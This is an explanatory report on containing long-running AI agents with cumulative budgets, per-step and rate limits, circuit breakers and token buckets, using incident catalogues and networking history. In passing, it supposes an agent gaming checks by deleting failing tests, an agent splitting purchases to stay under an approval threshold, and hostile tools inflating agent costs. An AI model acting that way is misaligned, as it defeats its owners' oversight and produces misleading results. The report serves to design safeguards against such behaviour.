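# Cumulative budgets and rate limits for long-running AI agents

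## What it means to put an agent on a budget

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out through a tool such as a command line or a web browser, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. A budget caps the total an agent may consume or do before it has to stop. The cap is often on money or working time, but it can also be on the number of emails the agent sends or the chance that its work causes serious damage.

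Cumulative caps matter because agents now work for long stretches with nobody watching, and a limit on each action does not limit the total across actions. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt containing instructions and the user's request, then converts it into tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for, each typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop ends when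 the model answers without requesting another tool call.

One model call together with the action it leads to is a *step*. Everything that happens on one task, from start to stop, is a *run*. (Product documentation often says "turn" for a step, while Bolin uses "turn" for the whole sequence from the user's message to the final reply.)

Anthropic gives an example in the documentation of its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. In the first step, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. In the second, it reads the relevant files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. The fourth step is only a message reporting success.

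That run took four steps because the problem was small. The loop has no preset number of repetitions, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies. Anthropic warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can run long, since without limits the loop continues until the model stops on its own. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) shows how hard it is to guess the length of a run. An agent with web search had a ten-cent cap for writing a market overview. It stopped at twelve cents after eleven tool calls, having written nothing. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83, about fifteen times the cost at the first stop.

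Run lengths in actual use vary even more. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work without human intervention lasted around 45 seconds, as The Decoder reported from Anthropic's data, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Users have also been handing over larger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. Some runs may have no intended end. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex keeps working, and creates follow-up tasks for itself, until someone puts it "to sleep".

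Long runs also use more tokens per step than short ones, because each model call sends the history again. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and every step adds *d* more, then *n* steps read *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With *p* = 10,000 and *d* = 300, the 200th step reads 69,700 tokens, and the 200 steps together read almost 8 million. Providers can cache the unchanged part of the prompt and reuse the computation, so that, according to Bolin, the work of running the model grows only linearly with the number of steps. The program can also replace the history with a shorter summary when the prompt passes some threshold, and the prompt then grows again from that shorter length.

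An agent can also start a sub-agent to do part of its work. The sub-agent runs its own loop and returns only its final answer. If the product allows it, sub-agents can start further sub-agents, so a run can be a tree of loops, with many running at once.

### Four quantities to limit

The example used throughout is a coding agent with two sub-agents, one for reading documentation and one for testing. One evening, a company asks the agent to move an online shop to a new version of a software library and get all the tests to pass. The company expects to spend about $20. Together, the three agents take two steps a minute on average, and each step costs ten cents and reads 40,000 tokens. If they ran for eight hours without intervention, they would take 960 steps, spend $96 and read about 38 million tokens.

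Money, tokens and time are *resources* that a run consumes. *Speed* is how much happens per minute or per hour. *Effects* are what the agent does to the outside world. The coding agent can write to the company's code repository, delete records in a database, send email and rent cloud servers on the company's card, and the owner might allow ten emails, fifty deletions and $30 of purchases in one run. The amount of resources an agent uses is a poor guide to its effects, since it can spend $15 on reading and change nothing, or delete a database in a step that costs ten cents. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between internal budgets, which come from the agent's computation, and external budgets, which come from its actions.

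The fourth quantity is the *probability of harm*. Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious damage, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one such event in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, or about 2% after 200 steps and 9% after 960. An owner who would accept a 2% chance but not a 9% chance has, in effect, a budget for risk. This is the hardest of the four budgets to enforce, because nobody can measure the chance of harm as directly as a program can read the price of a model call.

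### Kinds of limit

A *per-step limit* is a cap that a program checks against one action or one model call, without counting earlier ones. If the coding agent may spend at most $0.50 on each model call, all 960 of its average steps pass.

A *rate limit* caps how much may happen per unit of time, and the allowance refills as time passes. The coding agent takes two steps a minute, so it would never reach a limit of ten. An agent that worked at that limit all night would take 4,800 steps and spend $480. Model providers set far higher limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 4,000 requests a minute as the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, which would permit 5.76 million requests a day. Anthropic therefore sets separate spending limits, starting at $500 a month for an organisation on its Start tier.

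A *cumulative budget* caps the total an agent uses over a whole run or period. With a $20 budget, the coding agent stops after 200 steps, which take an hour and forty minutes.

The run stops at $20 only if the budget is a *hard cap*, a limit that prevents further action once the total reaches it. If reaching $20 just sends the owner an email, the limit is an alert, and the run may well continue to $96 while the owner sleeps.

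A *circuit breaker* stops a run at a sign of trouble, regardless of how much the agent has used so far. Docker's *Agent Configuration* includes a simple one that, by default, ends a run after five identical tool calls in a row. At ten cents a step, a breaker like this would stop a stuck coding agent after about fifty cents of wasted work, long before it reached the $20 budget.

The word "token" can mean either a unit of text or a unit in a *token bucket*. A token bucket is a common way of enforcing a rate limit, using an allowance that refills at a steady pace and shrinks with each permitted action. Anthropic's rate limits involve both meanings, since they use a token bucket to control how many text tokens an organisation may process per minute. From here on, this report uses "token" only for a unit of text and calls the units in a bucket *credits*.

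Products count even text tokens differently. Anthropic's per-minute input limits generally exclude tokens that the model reads from the cache, but Docker's cumulative token budget includes them. The 200-step run from the formula above would therefore use almost 8 million tokens of Docker's budget, although the conversation never grew much beyond 70,000 tokens.

### What a budget guarantees

Containment by budget is meant to limit an agent's total spending, whatever the agent intends. The program around the model records spending in a *ledger* and counts it against the budget. The same limit therefore applies to an agent that has misunderstood its task and to one that is following hostile instructions it found on a web page. The limit also does not depend on the agent's own estimate of what it will spend. Lin and colleagues asked five frontier agents in four environments to predict their remaining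 spending as they worked, and found that stronger agents were not reliably better at it, with a correlation of only about 0.35 between ability and budget-awareness.

A budget does not ensure that the actions within it are good. The coding agent could spend well under a dollar getting all the tests to pass by deleting the ones that fail. If it were allowed ten emails, it could send the customer list to the wrong address in the first one. Handling these cases requires rules about which actions an agent may take and review of its work, while a budget limits the damage when the rules and review miss something.

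A budget is only as reliable as the ledger that tracks the agent's spending. Unrecorded spending does not use up the budget, and resetting the ledger gives the agent a fresh allowance. Both problems occur in real products.

### How one product declares its limits

Docker Agent is a tool that runs agents from a configuration file. Docker's *Budget* explains two ways of declaring limits in that file: a run-wide `budget`, which covers every agent in the run, and named `budgets`, which individual agents join by listing the name. Each can cap cost in dollars, tokens and working time. For the coding agent, leaving out the lines that choose models and give instructions, the file might contain this:

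```yaml
budget:
  max_cost: 20.00
  max_tokens: 10000000
  max_time: 3h

budgets:
  helpers:
    max_cost: 5.00

agents:
  root:
    sub_agents: [reader, tester]
  reader:
    budgets: [helpers]
  tester:
    budgets: [helpers]
```

The two sub-agents here share a single $5 budget rather than getting $5 each. Docker chose this design because if every sub-agent brought its own budget, an agent could multiply its budget by starting more of them. Whatever the sub-agents spend also counts towards the $20. The first limit to run out stops the whole run, so the sub-agents could end it by using up their $5 while most of the $20 remained. Otherwise, at the average figures above, the run would reach the cost limit first, after 200 steps and about 8 million tokens.

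When a Docker Agent run reaches a limit, it stops for good. The program reports which limit the run reached, and the owner has to edit the file to raise it. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, a run in its Managed Agents service instead pauses at its cap with its files and history intact, and resumes when someone changes or removes the cap.

Docker acknowledges several gaps in its limits. The program checks them between steps, so a run can exceed a limit by whatever the current step uses. Anthropic says the overshoot in its own service is at most one model request per parallel agent. On that basis, three agents sharing a $20 budget, each with a per-step limit of $0.50, could spend up to $21.50, which is one good reason to set a per-step limit as well as a budget. If Docker Agent has no price for a model, it adds nothing to the cost total for that model and can only show a warning.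 The counters are kept in memory, so restarting the server resets them to zero even when the agent resumes an old conversation. The budgets also do not cover work that Docker Agent hands to an outside coding program. By default, there is no budget and no limit on the number of steps. Docker advises setting a maximum number of steps for agents with powerful tools and calls 20 to 50 typical in development.

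The budget also covers only one session, so twenty sessions capped at $20 each can spend $400. This matters for an owner with a *fleet*, meaning many agents that act for the same person or company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers often run several coding agents at once, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends budgets at several levels, including one per task and one per day.

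Docker's three fields measure resources and don't count emails, deletions or purchases, so the coding agent's owner would have to enforce limits on those actions somewhere else.

### Why networking is a source of ideas

Network engineers have been limiting senders they could not trust since the 1980s. Any computer on the early internet could send any amount of data, and the network could not force it to slow down. *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, a memo from January 1984, notes that a few badly behaved hosts can congest a network by themselves. Nagle (1985) analysed the incentives behind the problem in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*. Each computer gets more capacity by sending more packets (the small units in which data travels), but when all of them do so, total throughput falls, possibly to zero.

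Nagle considered ordering every computer to behave well, but doubted that this would work because good behaviour is hard to define from the outside. The alternative was to change how the network handles packets, so that a badly behaved computer could send as much as it wanted without gaining a larger share. Nobody had to find out whether the sender was greedy or broken. The owner of an agent is in a similar position, because it is fairly easy to count a model's tool calls but hard to establish why the model requested them.

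The analogy with networks fails for actions that can't be undone. A network can enforce its limits by delaying or discarding packets because the sender can transmit a lost packet again, so a mistake causes only a short delay. An agent often can't undo a completed payment, an email that someone has read, or the deletion of a database that has no backup. For model calls, a check that comes one step late costs the owner of the coding agent at most fifty cents. The same delay on the $30 allowance for purchases could let through an order for a $5,000 server.

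## Why limits on single steps fail over long runs

A per-step limit caps the total only if something else caps the number of steps. If each step costs at most *L*, then *n* steps cost at most *nL*. With a limit of $0.50 on each model call, the owner of the coding agent knows that a night of 960 steps will cost no more than $480. That is a poor guarantee for someone who expected to spend $20, and there is no guarantee at all if nobody knows how large *n* will be.

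Even in ordinary runs, *n* is hard to predict because an agent may repeat a failed step, start other agents, or take thirty small actions where one large one would have been enough. The typical step can also use more of the budget as the run goes on while staying below *L*.

### Repetition

Suppose a program blocks any action with more than a 0.1% chance of causing a serious error, and every action the agent takes has exactly a 0.1% chance, so all of them pass. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one serious error in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. It reaches 50% after 693 steps and 95% after about 3,000. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 steps, the owner would have to reduce the risk of each step to about 1 in 100,000.

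If the average risk of a serious error is 0.1% per step, a run of 1,000 steps contains one such error on average, whether or not the steps are independent. Dependence changes how the errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent misunderstands its task at the start of one run in ten and then has a 1% chance of a serious error at every step, while the other nine runs have no serious errors. The average risk is still 0.1% per step, but only about 10% of runs contain an error, and those runs contain about ten each. At one extreme, all 1,000 steps go wrong together or none does, and the chance of a damaged run is 0.1%. At the other, no run contains more than one error, so every run must contain exactly one to keep the average at one.

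Real agents' errors probably tend to cluster. Each prompt includes the model's earlier output, so a mistaken assumption from step 40 may still be there at step 400. Agents that use the same model can also share a blind spot and fail together. For the same average risk, clustering means that probably fewer than 63% of runs suffer damage, but those that do probably average more than one or two errors. Agents can also notice and undo mistakes, so the calculation should count only the errors that remain.

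If an agent keeps retrying a failing tool at ten cents a call, 10,000 attempts cost $1,000. A program that checks only the price of each call treats the last attempt the same as the first.

### Growing histories

When an agent rereads its history at every step, the total number of tokens it reads grows much faster than the number of steps. If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000 more, the agent reads about 5 million tokens in 100 steps and about 20 million in 200, so doubling the length of the run quadruples the total. The largest call in the 200-step run reads 200,000 tokens. A per-step limit of 200,000 would never stop that run, even though its total is about a hundred times the limit.

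Caching makes rereading the history cheaper but does not change the pattern much. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the rereading would cost as much as 595,000 ordinary tokens over 100 steps and 2.19 million over 200, so the longer run would still cost 3.7 times as much.

Summarising the history works better. Suppose that whenever the history reaches 100,000 tokens, the program replaces it with a 20,000-token summary. Over the 200 steps, the model then reads 10.5 million tokens instead of 20 million, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries. From then on, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

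Summarising has its own problems. Two entries in *Token Budgets* describe Claude Code getting stuck in a loop while summarising its history, and one user spent $235 in four days as a result. The developers of smolagents, another tool for building agents, decided not to shorten the history at all. One explained that shortening it "would introduce silent errors", since the agent might lose something it needed without anyone noticing.

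Whoever runs a tool controls what it adds to the agent's history. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed that hostile tools can draw an agent into long chains of calls and raise the cost of a request by up to 658 times while the agent still completes the task. A token cap on the whole run limits this cost even when the final answer is correct.

### Fan-out

An agent that starts sub-agents can multiply its spending quickly. Suppose a product limits each agent to three sub-agents, and every agent starts all three until the tree reaches six levels below the first agent. The tree then contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 agents, and none of them has broken the limit. With *b* sub-agents per agent and *d* levels below the first agent, the tree contains (*b*^(*d* + 1) − 1)/(*b* − 1) agents.

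If each of these agents took 20 steps at ten cents a step, it would spend only $2, but the whole tree would spend $2,186. In the coding example, each agent takes a step about every 90 seconds. If every agent started its three children in its first step, all 1,093 would be running within ten minutes, together spending about $73 a minute. A three-hour limit on elapsed time would not help, because the whole tree would finish in about forty minutes.

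Fan-out also brings back the problem of repetition, because the tree takes 21,860 steps in total. If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious damage, the risk is 0.2% for one agent's 20 steps and about 89% for the whole tree.

A cap on depth helps, but changing it by one level makes a large difference. If each agent starts three others, a run with three levels below the first agent has 40 agents in total, and a run with four has 121. A cap on the total number of agents in the run is easier to reason about. A shared budget is better still because it also accounts for how much work each agent does.

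### Splitting

A company might let a purchasing agent place any order of up to $50,000 and require a manager's approval above that. The agent could then place thirty orders of $49,000, for a total of $1.47 million, without needing approval for any of them. With a $5,000 cap, it could still reach the same total in 294 orders. Similarly, if a database limits each deletion request to 100 records, an agent can still delete 100,000 records in 1,000 requests.

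The agent can get around the rule without trying to. Thirty offices may each have asked for equipment, or the agent may have found that smaller orders went through after the program rejected a large one.

The remedy is to add the orders together before comparing them with a limit. Under a cumulative budget of $200,000, the agent could place four orders of $49,000, and the program would refuse the fifth. The total has to include orders from every agent that buys for the company, or thirty agents could place one order each. A cumulative budget also gets in the way of legitimate work. If thirty offices need equipment, someone has to review the total and approve a larger budget, which is arguably what the company wanted from its approval rule.

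### A catalogue of overruns

The incidents in *Token Budgets* give some idea of which of these problems occur in practice. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, compiled them from GitHub, where developers publish software and users report faults as "issues". Khan chose 21 frameworks (software for building or running agents). Each had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either offered some kind of budget or token limit or had an issue whose title mentioned overspending.

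Khan then searched their issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each had to report a dollar loss or a multiplied token count, describe a specific failure mode, or show that the project's maintainers had acknowledged the problem. Of the 110 issues, 63 are confirmed incidents in which a user reported an overrun. In another 28, maintainers admit that a budget feature was missing or broken. A further 14 are requests for such a feature, and 5 are borderline.

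Khan sorted all 110 entries, and not only the confirmed incidents, into eight clusters by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that are hard to observe | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to many agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
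| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

The table includes repetition, growth and fan-out but not splitting, probably because Khan was looking for overspending on models and not for purchases or deletions. The second-largest cluster, poor cost reporting, is a different kind of problem because it makes people less likely to notice overspending but doesn't cause it. A per-step limit would have caught some of the failures in the table, such as a single model call that used up to 2 million tokens and a single image that, converted to text, overflowed the context 31-fold.

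A second rater, Zahid Hussain, relabelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels, using the same four categories: a bug that the framework had fixed, an unfixed bug, a statement by a maintainer, and a feature request. The two raters agreed 89% of the time. Because some agreement would happen by chance, Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ is about 0.35, which gives a kappa of 0.837. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

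For the eight mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44. The raters agreed reasonably well about costs that are hard to observe (0.78) and about media (0.65), but often disagreed about the rest. This is not surprising, because many incidents involve more than one mechanism, such as a retry loop that also makes the context grow. Khan calls the grouping exploratory. Retry loops may well be the most common mechanism in the catalogue, but another reader could easily get a count other than 27.

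Khan reached the figure of 63 confirmed incidents through a separate grouping that the four labels alone do not determine, so the kappa of 0.837 does not directly measure agreement on that figure.

Most of the catalogue's recorded losses come from one user, who lost about $2,150. Maintainers often fixed bugs quickly, in several cases by the day after the report, but by then at least one user had lost money. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before it cost a user money. This finding is limited, because nobody has a reason to file an issue when a budget works.

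Khan chose the 21 projects partly because they showed signs of budget trouble, so finding it in them proves little about other projects. Khan therefore checked a second group of 20 projects, ranked by stars under the search term "LLM agent", with no filter for budget problems. Khan read 186 of their 3,461 issues and found 63 that seemed to qualify (the number of confirmed incidents is also 63, by coincidence). These issues came from 12 of the 20 projects, and the four main mechanisms appeared again. The evidence is weaker than in the first group because Khan coded these issues alone and had the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63.

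The second group makes it much harder to dismiss overruns as a quirk of a few badly built frameworks, but it does not show how common they are. Estimating that would require the total number of runs, which issue trackers don't record. The trackers also leave out private incidents, and the catalogue has nothing from closed products such as Cursor. The rise from 18 entries in 2023 to 52 in 2025 is not good evidence that overruns are becoming more frequent, because many more people were building and using agents by 2025.

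### Two expensive loops

Two larger incidents have attracted wider attention. In the first, two agents reportedly talked to each other for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a Medium blog post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) says a company called GetOnStack was using the agents to research market data.

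*What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, published by Data Party THU, seems to be a repost of the original account. It describes four agents built with LangChain, whose family of frameworks has the most entries in Khan's catalogue. The agents cost $127 in the first week and $18,400 in the fourth. Some versions also give the agents' roles as research, analysis, verification and summary, which Anhaia attributes to the Tech Startups article.

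The published weekly bills don't add up to $47,000. Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* lists bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658. The other $21,342 could have come from later days or other costs, but ZenML's summary places the whole $47,000 within four weeks. GetOnStack later developed a platform for deploying agents safely, so it had a commercial reason to tell the story. A long, unnoticed loop is entirely plausible, but we have only the company's word for the exact amount.

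Even on the lower figures, a cumulative budget of $500 a week, about four times the first week's bill, would have stopped the agents in the second week. A limit on individual messages would probably have done nothing, because the problem was that messages kept coming.

The second incident comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, that draws on its own field observations. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, covered the report for the security press, and Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays the details. A global financial-services company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent found a corrupted record with an empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem,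 making more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. Nobody had attacked the agent. Mandiant does not name the company, so outsiders can't check the figures.

By these numbers, the agent averaged more than 250 calls a minute at a little over $3 each. A per-step limit of $5 would have let every call through, assuming they all cost roughly the same. So would a rate limit of 4,000 requests a minute like Anthropic's, about sixteen times the agent's average pace. A budget of $20 would have stopped the agent after about six calls.

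Churchill argues for a hard cap that a program checks before each paid action, not just an alert or a billing dashboard. Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. Both suggestions would help limit the bill, but they would do less about the agent's permission to write directly to the billing databases, which allowed it to disrupt live transactions. Even a few calls could have done some of that damage, so the company also needed to restrict what the agent could change.

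If the whole $47,000 fell within the eleven days, GetOnStack's agents spent about $178 an hour, and the accounting agent spent about 280 times as much per hour. A limit of $500 an hour would have stopped the accounting agent in less than a minute but let GetOnStack's agents run indefinitely. A cumulative budget of $1,000 would have stopped both, the accounting agent in just over a minute and GetOnStack's agents in about six hours.

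### Better models and longer runs

Models are improving quickly, and better ones should get stuck less often and make fewer serious errors. On a fixed job, if the chance of a serious error per step falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 independent steps falls from 63% to under 10%. A better model may also finish the job in fewer steps, which lowers the risk and the cost.

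But people give better models bigger jobs. At the lower error rate, a run of 10,000 steps again has a 63% chance of at least one error, and so do ten agents taking 1,000 steps each, counted together. When errors are rare and independent, the risk depends almost entirely on the error rate multiplied by the total number of steps, so taking ten times as many steps cancels out a tenfold reduction in the error rate.

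Aerospike's *AI agents in production* reports estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest task that agents can complete about half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that this length had been doubling every 212 days, and in January 2026 it revised the figure to 131 days, or roughly a sevenfold increase each year. If owners lengthened their runs at that pace and the amount of work in each step stayed the same, the error rate per step would have to fall about sevenfold each year to keep the risk per run constant.

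METR's measure partly supports the optimists, because an agent must become more reliable to complete longer tasks at the same success rate. But that success rate stays at about one half, so an owner who always assigns the longest task an agent can manage at that level will see about half the tasks fail, however good the model becomes. A failed task isn't necessarily harmful, and most owners can choose shorter tasks when failure would be serious.

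Better models also don't prevent overruns caused by the software around them. In Khan's catalogue, 40 of the 110 entries concern costs that are hard to observe, missing budget features or dropped settings, though that number is approximate because agreement between raters was weak. An agent can also spend too much without making a mistake. Rereading a growing history costs just as much when every step is correct, and an agent that is good at coordinating sub-agents has more reason to start them.

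## Limiting speed with token buckets

A token bucket limits how fast an agent can act, but still lets it do several things at once after a quiet spell. The bucket has two settings, a refill rate *r* and a capacity *b*. Credits build up at rate *r* until the bucket holds *b*, and then stop. Every action has a price in credits, such as one credit for each email or one for each cent of spending. When the agent asks for an action, the program around the model takes these steps:

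1. It adds the credits that have built up since the last request, up to the capacity *b*.
2. It compares the number of credits with the price of the action.
3. If there are enough, it deducts the price and carries out the action.
4. If there are too few, it deducts nothing and either delays the action or refuses it.

The program only has to store the current number of credits and the time of the last update. If several sub-agents share a bucket, the program must check that there are enough credits and deduct them in one indivisible operation, or two sub-agents could use the same credit.

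### The most an agent can spend

In any period of length *τ*, the agent can spend at most *b* + *rτ* credits, because the bucket holds at most *b* credits at the start and at most *rτ* arrive during the period. An agent reaches this maximum by starting with a full bucket, emptying it at once and then spending each new credit as it arrives.

Conversely, if the bucket starts full and an agent's requests never exceed *b* + *rτ* in any period of length *τ*, the program never refuses one. Suppose it did, and let *τ* be the time from when the bucket was last full to the first refusal. In that time, *rτ* credits arrived and none overflowed, so the credits used plus the credits left add up to *b* + *rτ*. The refused action needed more credits than were left, so the agent requested more than *b* + *rτ* in that period.

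Suppose an agent's email bucket refills at 10 credits an hour and holds 20. The agent can send 30 emails in the first hour, 260 in the first day and 7,220 in thirty days. The capacity accounts for two thirds of the emails in the first hour, but only 20 of the 7,220 over thirty days. To limit the agent to 200 emails in thirty days without changing the capacity, the owner would have to cut the refill to one email every four hours, which would be inconvenient on a busy afternoon.

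If *r* is zero, the agent can spend at most *b* in total, however long it runs. A cumulative budget is therefore a token bucket that doesn't refill. If *r* is positive, the total can grow without limit.

### Delaying or refusing

Network engineers call it *shaping* when a program delays traffic that exceeds a limit, and *policing* when the program drops it. For an agent, the choice affects the bill. If the program refuses a tool call, it returns the refusal to the model as the call's result, and the model may try again. An email credit arrives every six minutes in the example above, so a coding agent that takes two steps a minute at ten cents each could spend $1.20 on retries for one email. If the program instead holds the email until a credit arrives, and doesn't call the model in the meantime, the wait costs nothing.

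But a delayed action may no longer make sense by the time it happens. If the agent asks to send 100 emails at six in the evening, the last one leaves at two in the morning, perhaps long after someone has fixed the fault it describes. A program that delays actions should therefore limit the queue's length and cancel actions that have waited too long. For payments and deletions, it is probably safer to refuse the action and tell the model when to ask again.

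### Leaky buckets and the generic cell rate algorithm

The same method is also called a leaky bucket. In this version, each action adds water to a bucket that leaks at rate *r*, and the program refuses any action that would make the bucket overflow. The amount of water equals *b* minus the number of credits, so both versions allow the same actions.

Jonathan Turner described the idea in 1986, using a counter for each user that rose with every packet and fell at a steady rate. The network discarded packets that pushed the counter over a threshold. In 1991, Rene Cruz used a limit of the form *b* + *rτ* to calculate the longest possible delays for traffic in a network. Some textbooks instead use "leaky bucket" for a queue that releases packets at a fixed pace and allows no bursts, so a product described as a leaky bucket may use either method.

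The *generic cell rate algorithm* comes from networks that sent data in cells of equal size. The only time it stores is *x*, when the next action would be due at the normal pace. Let *T* = 1/*r* be the normal gap between actions, and let *s* be how early an action may come. The algorithm refuses an action at time *t* if *t* < *x* − *s*, and otherwise changes *x* to max(*t*, *x*) + *T*.

With *s* = (*b* − 1)*T*, this gives the same results as a token bucket in which every action uses one credit. In the email example, *T* is 6 minutes and *s* is 114 minutes. If the agent has been idle and sends twenty emails at noon, *x* moves to 2 p.m., and the program refuses the next email until 12:06. The program can easily save *x*, a single time, to disk so that the agent doesn't get another *b* credits from a full bucket at every restart.

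### Bursts at the edge of a window

Many programs use a simpler method, a counter that goes back to zero at the start of each minute or hour. Its weakness is that a client can send too many requests around the reset. *Rate limiting algorithms*, a guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, gives the example of a client with a limit of 100 requests a minute that sends 100 in the last second of one minute and 100 in the first second of the next. The client has sent 200 requests in two seconds, although the counter never went above 100.

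*CLEF* (2018), a paper on detecting oversized flows of internet traffic, distinguishes between limits that apply to periods starting at any time and limits that apply only to periods starting at certain times. A token bucket is the first kind, and a resetting counter is the second.

Scherrer, Vliegen and colleagues (2023), in *ALBUS*, tested whether random reset times would help programs that routers use to find bursts of hostile traffic. They replayed five seconds of recorded traffic, added bursts that exceeded the burst allowance by 20%, and found no clear improvement. Lengthening the window can hide a burst that is followed by a pause, and shortening it makes ordinary fluctuations look like violations.

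These programs also had to use approximate counts because a router handles millions of flows with little fast memory, so the result applies only loosely to agents. A company with a few dozen agents can avoid approximation by keeping an exact bucket for each limit. Scherrer and colleagues' own algorithm also uses exact leaky buckets, with approximate counters only to choose which flows to track.

Another fix is a *sliding window*, which always covers the most recent minute or hour. The exact version stores the time of every action and counts the recent ones. This is easy for an agent that sends a few hundred emails, but takes a lot of memory for a large website.

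Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from excess traffic, estimates the number of recent requests instead. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats gives the example of a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the current one, which began 15 seconds ago. The last 60 seconds include three quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit.

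In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of requests. The estimated rate differed from the real one by 6% on average. Three sources exceeded the limit by less than 15% and were not blocked. Every source that the method did block was over the limit.

Those figures describe the traffic that Cloudflare received, and a sender who deliberately exploited the estimate could get more requests past the limit. The formula assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread. If all 50 came in the last second of that minute, the client could send almost 50 more over the next minute, as the older requests count for less in the estimate. A token bucket that holds 50 credits and refills at 50 a minute has the same worst case, because *b* + *rτ* is 100 for one minute.

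Both methods still allow double the limit over a full minute, but they prevent two full bursts back to back, since the second fifty requests have to arrive gradually. An owner who wants at most *Q* actions in any period of length *W* can store the time of every action, or choose a bucket whose capacity *b* and refill rate *r* satisfy *b* + *rW* = *Q*. With a capacity of 25 and a refill of 25 a minute, the client could never make more than 50 requests in any minute, but its long-run rate would be halved to 25 a minute.

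Cloudflare's system also updates its counts in the background to avoid delaying requests, so some extra requests can get through before the block begins. That hardly matters for web pages, but a program that controls purchases has to count each one before allowing it.

### Saved-up credits

An agent that has sent nothing for two hours has 20 email credits and can use them all within a second or two. Bursts can be useful when the agent has several people to notify, but the owner may not want 20 emails to go out before anyone can react. A smaller capacity would prevent this, but the agent could not then catch up after a quiet period.

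A second bucket solves the problem by limiting the peak rate separately. Suppose it holds two credits and refills at one a minute, and every email needs a credit from both buckets. The agent can still send twenty emails with its saved credits, but this now takes at least 18 minutes. If the first two contain an obvious mistake, someone has a chance to stop the rest.

*A Two Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999) gives exact rules for a network meter of this type. The meter has one bucket for the peak rate and one for a lower, committed rate, and both start full. If the peak bucket has too few credits for a packet, the meter marks the packet red and deducts nothing. If the peak bucket has enough but the committed bucket doesn't, the meter marks the packet yellow and deducts its size from the peak bucket only. If both have enough, the meter marks the packet green and deducts its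 size from both. A network might then discard red packets, deliver yellow ones when it has room and deliver green ones reliably.

For an agent, green could mean that the action goes ahead, yellow that a person has to approve it, and red that it must wait. Yellow actions should not go through with only a warning, because the committed rate would then limit nothing and the agent could send 1,440 emails a day (one a minute) instead of 240.

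A companion specification, *A Single Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999), describes a meter with only one rate, whose second bucket fills only when the first is full. The meter sorts bursts by size but doesn't slow them down, so the twenty emails could still go out in a second. It would suit an owner who is happy with small bursts and wants a person to look at large ones.

### Staying just under the rate

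Peak limits don't help against an agent that spaces its actions evenly. An agent that sends ten emails an hour never empties its bucket, but it still sends 7,200 emails in thirty days.

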